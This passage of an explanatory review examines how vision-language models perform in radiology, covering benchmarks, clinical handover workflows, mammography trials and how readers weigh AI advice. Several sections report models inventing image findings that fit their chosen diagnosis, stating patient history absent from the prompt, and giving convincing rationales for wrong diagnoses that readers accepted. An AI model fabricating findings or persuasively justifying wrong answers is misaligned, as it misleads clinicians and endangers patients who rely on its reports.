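| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 90% | 62% | 51% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 86% | 58% | 45% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 99% | 85% | 57% | 44% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 82% | 53% | 38% | 33% |
| Grok-3 | 99% | 87% | 56% | 38% | 33% |

Here all five models were worse at diagnosis than at identifying lesions, as expected if diagnosis depends on the lesion. The biggest drop came earlier, between identifying the body part and identifying the organ. A model that can't reliably identify the organ will have trouble identifying what is wrong with it. The claim of overdiagnosis concerns models that get the diagnosis right but the lesion wrong on the same image, and the averages don't show how often this happened. The test with erased lesions, which o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, is still better evidence for that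 claim.

### RadSight

In *RadSight*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave progressively easier tasks to a medical model that kept missing abnormalities when it wrote CT reports. The model still failed when they asked only whether a particular disease was present, and when they asked only for a lesion's location, size or shape.

Liu and colleagues then built a large benchmark for these basic skills, using chest X-rays and CT scans. The eight comparison models, all open and with at most about 8 billion parameters, scored between 27 and 41 out of 100 on lesion attributes. When they had to draw a box around a finding on a 2D image, the best model averaged a 22% overlap with the reference box. The comparison didn't include GPT, Gemini or Claude.

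RadSight is meant to improve perception by training on 4.56 million questions about the attributes and locations of findings before it learns to diagnose. The larger version scored 54 on attributes and 35% on overlap. Adding this training stage to a model with only basic training raised its score for identifying the right abnormalities in CT reports from 15.9 to 26.2, and the finished versions scored about 36. This supports the idea that better perception leads to better reports, although training on any 4.56 million extra questions might have helped somewhat.

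An outside test fits less well with the idea that better perception produced RadSight's gain. RadSight had no training on the question format of DeepTumorVQA, a set of questions about tumours on CT. It scored 58.0% on medical reasoning, against 35.4% for the best comparison model, but was slightly behind the best comparison models on recognition (59.3% against 60.1%) and measurement (27.8% against 29.5%). Better perception should have improved recognition and measurement too.

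### Invented findings

Models also describe things that aren't in the image. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 60 radiographs, 60 CT scans and 60 MRI scans from the archive of the university hospital in Aachen. Two radiologists picked the one image from each that best showed the problem. Seven models interpreted every image twice, once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Two radiologists then checked the descriptions for invented findings.

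| | Image alone | Image and clinical context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| At least one invented finding | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Wrong type of scan or body region | 6.8% | 2.5% |

(The paper also gives 83.5% for invented findings without context, but its own counts yield 81.4%.)

The models rarely misidentified the body part, but they invented findings in most of their answers. In one case, GPT-4o described a compression fracture on a CT of a normal spine. The best model, Gemini 2.0, was right 29.2% of the time over both rounds and invented findings in 51.7% of its answers. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so current models probably make these errors less often.

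The invented findings tended to fit the diagnosis. When given clinical context, Gemini 2.0 invented a finding in 43.3% of cases, and the findings it described were plausible for its stated diagnosis in 95.6%. At least 38.9% of its answers therefore contained an invented finding and still fit the diagnosis. A doctor who checked only whether the description matched the diagnosis would have accepted nearly all of the answers with invented findings.

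*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a patient with a cavernoma, a cluster of abnormal blood vessels in the brain, which had bled. The model diagnosed neurocysticercosis, a tapeworm infection of the brain, and reported the textbook signs of that infection (cysts, the head of a tapeworm and a "dot sign"). It may have misread the image and reasoned correctly from what it thought was there, or it may have chosen the diagnosis first and then reported signs to match. The same doubt applies to GPT-5's error about kidney cysts, which Datta and colleagues classify as an error of perception.

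### Longer reasoning

More time to reason barely helped GPT-5 in the API test by Datta and colleagues, which suggests that hasty interpretation is not the models' main problem. GPT-5 scored 25% at low effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high, while its mean response time rose from 10.5 to 28.8 and then 65.6 seconds.

With 50 cases, the test could have missed a modest benefit, and GPT-5 reasons to some extent even at low effort. Yao and colleagues compared newer models with and without reasoning and found a larger difference. GPT-5.2's score rose from 49.9% to 54.9% at its highest setting, and other models typically gained 5 to 7 points. Their cases include a history and several images, so a model has more to combine than in a RadLE case. *MMGist* (2026), a general benchmark, found a similar pattern in models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with more effort helping mostly on science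 and logic questions. It concludes that the quality of the visual encoding limits perception.

Step-by-step reasoning can make models less accurate. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to answer medical image questions from five benchmarks, either in a word or phrase or after reasoning step by step. Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of 35 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy fell from 72.1% to 67.0%. The researchers think that when a model misdescribes the image at the start, it then reasons from that description and attends less to the image.

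To test this, they supplied the location of the relevant region and a good description of the image. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 66.2% to 84.5% with step-by-step reasoning and from 71.9% to 84.4% without it, so step-by-step reasoning was no longer a disadvantage. However, a stronger model wrote the descriptions, which may have given away some answers. Prompting a model to reason step by step also differs from the reasoning that developers train into models such as GPT-5.2, so the two results don't contradict each other.

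These experiments suggest that perception is the largest weakness, at least in models up to early 2026. They don't show whether this is also true of Claude Fable 5 and later models. They are also weaker evidence about knowledge, because most of them offer a list of answers or ask about common findings. RadLE, by contrast, requires the exact name of an unusual disease, which a model might not know even if it could describe the image perfectly.

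### What a reasoning trace can show

The RadLE taxonomy depends on what models write about their own reasoning, which is weak evidence of how they reach an answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) cites earlier experiments showing that the written reasoning of text-only models need not represent their decision process. Researchers test this by changing the reasoning, for example by replacing a finding, and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the finding probably played no part. A changed answer is harder to interpret because the model may just be following the edited text, a complication that *Position, Not Provenance* tries to remove for medical VLMs. *S-Chain* (2025) studied a medical model's reasoning about marked regions of an image and found that models often mention the right anatomy but make little use of the regions' coordinates.

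OpenAI and Google generally show chatbot users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, so a contradiction in a trace could come from the summary.

Datta and colleagues publish traces from all five models for a patient with a Spigelian hernia, in which bowel or fat pushes through a gap in the front of the abdominal wall. The models gave five different wrong answers: omental infarction, intussusception, midgut volvulus, small bowel obstruction and aortic aneurysm. None of the traces describes the abdominal wall. This looks like under-detection, but a model could also have detected the gap and left it out of its trace. RADAR, the abdominal CT model, confused tumours in its output even though its internal numbers separated them.

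GPT-5's trace for this patient also includes medical history, although the prompt contained none. It refers to an earlier diagnosis of Crohn's disease and includes the claim that the patient "already had ileocolic intussusception." This fits none of the six types. GPT-5 considered the same two conditions in the appendicitis case. That could be a coincidence, since both are standard possibilities on an abdominal CT. But the model could also have had access to an earlier conversation, despite the lab's precautions, which would mean the cases weren't fully independent.

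GPT-5 contradicts itself in a second published example, an MRI of a Dandy-Walker malformation (a defect of the cerebellum with a large cyst behind it). It first writes that an arrow points to a nodule in the cyst wall, then later rules out other diagnoses because there is no such nodule. The other four models got this case right, including Claude Opus 4.1, whose published accuracy on MRI is 0%. So either Claude's trace comes from outside the scored runs or the 0% figure is wrong.

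The appendicitis case shows how open to interpretation the labels are. Datta and colleagues write that GPT-5 settled on a diagnosis too early, but they also describe "an extended internal debate" between two kinds of intussusception and attribute the failure to poor localisation as well. Gemini 3.0 Pro's trace is more useful because a radiologist can check some of it, such as its placement of the appendix in front of the psoas muscle near the caecum, the first part of the large bowel. Its list of typical signs is less informative, because a model that had guessed appendicitis would write the same list.

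The labels are still useful to a radiologist correcting an AI-written draft, since an invented cyst has to be removed whatever caused it. To help developers find the cause, the lab could show GPT-5 the ureterocele again with the ballooning circled. If the model then named the disease, it had probably missed the ballooning the first time. If not, the lab could describe the finding in words. If the model still failed, it would probably lack the knowledge needed for the diagnosis.

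## What a benchmark score says about clinical use

A hospital shouldn't buy a model based on its RadLE score, even if the model matched the radiologists. The score measures how well the model names diseases on selected images. The smoker with the cough benefits only if doctors find the tumour sooner or more reliably than they would without the model. To show this benefit, researchers have to test the model on an ordinary mix of patients, give it the complete examination, measure what radiologists do with its answers, and check whether patients are better off. Most studies still evaluate the software alone, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026).

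### From selected images to ordinary patients

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, used a more realistic mix of cases than RadLE. The patients were adults who came to an emergency department with fever or breathing problems and had a chest X-ray and a CT on the same day. Three chest radiologists graded reports from five medical VLMs and from the hospital's radiologists without knowing the source of each report. A same-day CT can show whether a shadow on the X-ray was pneumonia, but requiring one excludes patients whose doctors saw no need for a CT, so some spectrum bias remains.

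On ordinary chest X-rays, the gap between models and radiologists can be small. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The readers found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports.

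A good result in one country or region may not hold in another. Datta told ReachMD that models that work well in the United States do worse in India, and that a model trained in north India often misses obvious fluid around the lung in patients from the south. Datta suggests first running models alongside normal care, so that hospitals can learn how the models fail without harming anyone.

Models also need the rest of the patient's file. The X-ray model in use at Northwestern Medicine receives the reason for the examination and one earlier study along with the new images (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*). That is more than RadLE's first version provided, but much less than a radiologist can look up.

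### Handover as a workflow

RadLE 2.0's handover index concerns a workflow in which the model reports the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a radiologist. How well this works depends on the confidence threshold. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, with these invented figures:

| Model's confidence | Scans | Errors if the model reports them | Errors if radiologists report them |
|---|---|---|---|
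| 95% or higher | 400 | 8 | 8 |
| 80 to 94% | 300 | 30 | 15 |
| Below 80% | 300 | 120 | 36 |

The hospital can now compare two thresholds with its current practice:

| | Radiologists report everything | Threshold of 95% | Threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the model reports alone | 0 | 400 (40%) | 700 (70%) |
| Model errors let through | 0 | 8 | 38 |
| Radiologists' errors on the rest | 59 | 51 | 36 |
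| All errors | 59 | 59 | 74 |

At the 95% threshold, radiologists read 40% fewer scans and the total number of errors stays the same. Lowering the threshold to 80% spares them another 300 scans but adds 15 errors, or one for every 20 additional scans spared.

The model in this example would be wrong on 158 of the 1,000 scans if it reported them all, against 59 for the radiologists. Although much less accurate, it could still safely report more than 40% of their scans, because most of its errors come with low confidence. The workflow fails if the model is often confident when it is wrong. If half of the 120 errors in the bottom row had come with 95% confidence, the stricter threshold would have let through 68 errors instead of 8. This is a realistic worry, given how confident the chest X-ray systems that Lotfinia and colleagues audited were in their wrong answers.

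The 40% also overstates the time saved if the confident cases are quicker to read. If a radiologist spends one minute on each of those 400 scans and three on each of the other 600, the model saves 400 of 2,200 minutes, or 18%.

### The Dutch mammography simulation

Researchers have tried handover on real mammograms, but only old ones. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a study by Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues, who used 41,469 screening examinations from Utrecht. They used half of the data to set the thresholds and the other half to test them.

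Two radiologists read each mammogram in the Dutch screening programme. In the simulation, an AI model first estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. When the uncertainty was low, the model either cleared the woman or recalled her for more tests, without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the other mammograms.

| Per 1,000 examinations | Two radiologists | AI with handover |
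|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Women recalled | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Examinations that radiologists read | 1,000 | 619 |

(RSNA also gives the recall rate with handover as 23.6.)

The model performed better on examinations where its estimated uncertainty was low, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 on the others. On the low-uncertainty examinations, it found 85.4% of the cancers, while two radiologists found 88.9%. Based on the published rates, that is a difference of about three cancers, too few to tell whether the model was really worse.

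In a simulation, however, the radiologists can't react to the new workflow. If they knew they were getting only the examinations the AI was unsure about, they might recall more women. Verboom also told AJMC (2025) that the numbers wouldn't carry over exactly to countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

Patients may also object, because most women want at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram. The AI alone would have made about 19% of the recall decisions. Having radiologists check these would add little work, since they amount to fewer than five examinations per 1,000. But no radiologist would have looked at the mammograms of the hundreds of women whom the AI cleared.

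### The Swedish randomised trial

A randomised trial can show what happens when radiologists work with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas, but it never decided a case alone.

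| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms. They also had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening failed to detect them. Their rate is a better measure of benefit than sensitivity, because screening can also find harmless cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so they could conclude that AI was not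 worse by that standard. They couldn't conclude that it prevented interval cancers, and none of these results measures survival.

Both studies tested narrow tools that look for breast cancer on mammograms, so neither is evidence about VLMs. The Dutch tool was a standalone model from ScreenPoint Medical (AuntMinnie, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). Researchers can set a threshold for one disease and one type of image using thousands of similar examinations, but they would have only a handful of examples of most diseases for a VLM that may name any disease on any scan.

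### VLMs in daily practice

The prospective studies of VLMs, which follow radiologists at work, have mainly measured time and report quality. At Northwestern, Huang et al. compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote with the help of an AI draft with the same number they had written earlier without one. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Colleagues of the radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists added corrections or other addenda about equally often (17 times with drafts and 16 without).

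The study was not randomised, and radiologists could choose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more often for easy cases. The reviewers agreed only moderately, which makes a small loss of accuracy easy to miss. The same research programme has since covered 52,230 CT studies, where drafts made reporting nearly a quarter more efficient (Carey, in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*).

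Huang and colleagues also tested whether the drafts could be used to alert doctors to collapsed lungs. The system ran silently on 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78, of which 56 showed a collapsed lung. It caught 24 of the 33 collapsed lungs that were both unexpected and urgent. The system took 24 seconds to flag an X-ray, while radiologists typically alerted the treating doctors after 24.5 minutes. One patient had gone home from the emergency department with a large collapsed lung that the preliminary reading had missed, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented the discharge, but no doctor saw the flags, so the study couldn't measure any benefit.

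Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, made a better comparison. Two junior radiologists reported each chest X-ray, one with a draft from a small VLM called Janus-Pro-CXR and one without. A senior radiologist then finalised the report. Drafts cut the time from 147 to 119 seconds and raised the average quality score from 4.11 to 4.37.

The juniors with drafts also diagnosed pneumonia more often, in 55.2% of cases against 36.4%. Bai and colleagues think the drafts gave them the confidence to turn "possible bilateral bronchitis" into "bilateral bronchitis", and they count this as a benefit. The added confidence is a benefit only if the patients had the disease, and "possible" was the better report if the X-ray was ambiguous.

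Both VLMs were built for X-rays, and general-purpose models may do much worse. When experts rated reports written by AI alone, Janus-Pro-CXR averaged 3.22, while GPT-4o, which is now an old model, averaged 1.72.

The most favourable accuracy figures come from Aidoc and concern its own report-drafting software. Radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had involved the software, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports produced with the software and 4.4% of those produced without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%. The CT difference would mean 20 fewer such errors per 1,000 scans, a large effect if confirmed. But the results are preliminary, and the reports were judged against another radiologist's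 opinion.

Time savings are harder to interpret. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues gave eight radiologists in Singapore a narrow detection tool with a report template. The median time per chest X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal ones. The radiologists deleted at least one of the tool's findings in 46.7% of cases, so they were still checking its output, but they added a finding in only 3.1%. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether 12 seconds is enough to notice a small tumour that the tool has missed.

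In another study, radiologists accepted AI-written chest X-ray reports more readily as the trial went on (Applied Radiology, *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times*, 2025). They may have learned when the drafts were reliable, or stopped checking them as carefully.

### Persuasive wrong advice

Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues studied when readers follow an AI model's advice. In their 2026 study, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases using a model's suggestions. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. The team credits the descriptions for the difference, but the models also differed, so the study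 can't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the model.

Song and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio above 1 means that a factor makes the event more likely.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | Reader handles the advice well | 3.82 |
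| More reader expertise | Reader handles the advice well | 2.06 |
| Better-written rationale | Reader rejects a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better-written rationale | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| More reader expertise | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |

If a reader would otherwise accept a wrong suggestion 40% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.71 raises that rate to 53%, and one of 0.54 lowers it to 26%. A good rationale therefore makes readers more likely to accept both correct and incorrect suggestions.

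One patient had a solitary fibrous tumour in the chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and justified this with a convincing description of the CT. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. For another patient, the model gave a good explanation. Three of five readers had missed a dangerous fungal infection, and all five diagnosed it correctly after reading the explanation.

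This makes the invented findings described earlier more dangerous, because they tend to fit the model's diagnosis and so make its rationale persuasive. The finding about model confidence is also less reassuring than it looks, because confidence helps readers only if it is higher when the model is right. Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence on the Korean ultrasound cases was hardly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

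AuntMinnie describes a study of 40 brain MRI cases in which GPT-4.1's suggestions helped novices more than experts. The doctors with the most to gain from advice are probably also the least able to recognise when it is wrong. The format of the advice may help somewhat. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step explanations led doctors to rely on a model more appropriately, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice (*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*).

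### Separating the roles of AI and radiologist

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research conclude from such problems that AI and radiologists should mostly not do the same task together. In an editorial that RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises, they argue that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves, so they either ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Several recent studies of generative AI have also failed to find the expected gain from combining it with physicians. They propose three ways to divide the work:

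- AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the rest get both.

A hospital could change who reads first depending on the setting, for instance the AI for overnight chest X-rays and the radiologist when teaching residents.

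The Swedish trial is the best counterexample. Its radiologists found more cancers with AI helping them with detection, which is the kind of assistance that Rajpurkar and Topol doubt. But the AI also decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, so we can't tell from the trial how much each use contributed. VLMs may well also cause problems that this tool didn't, because a paragraph of fluent reasoning is more persuasive than a mark on a mammogram.

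Dividing the work between radiologist and AI also still requires trusting the AI. A radiologist who relies on an AI summary of the records may never learn about an old scan that the summary left out. If AI handles some cases alone, the hospital has to decide in advance which ones, and for a VLM that decision depends on confidence values that are often poor. Having the radiologist interpret the scan before the AI contributes anything avoids most of these problems, but it saves the least reading time.

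Rajpurkar and Topol don't claim that AI is ready for all of these roles. They want pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. They suggest that independent bodies could certify systems for clinical use, since the FDA's safety reviews don't cover how a tool fits into a hospital's work. Hospitals would also have to keep checking the scans that AI clears without a radiologist. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of those scans were wrongly cleared, radiologists would have to read a random sample of 299 and find no errors.
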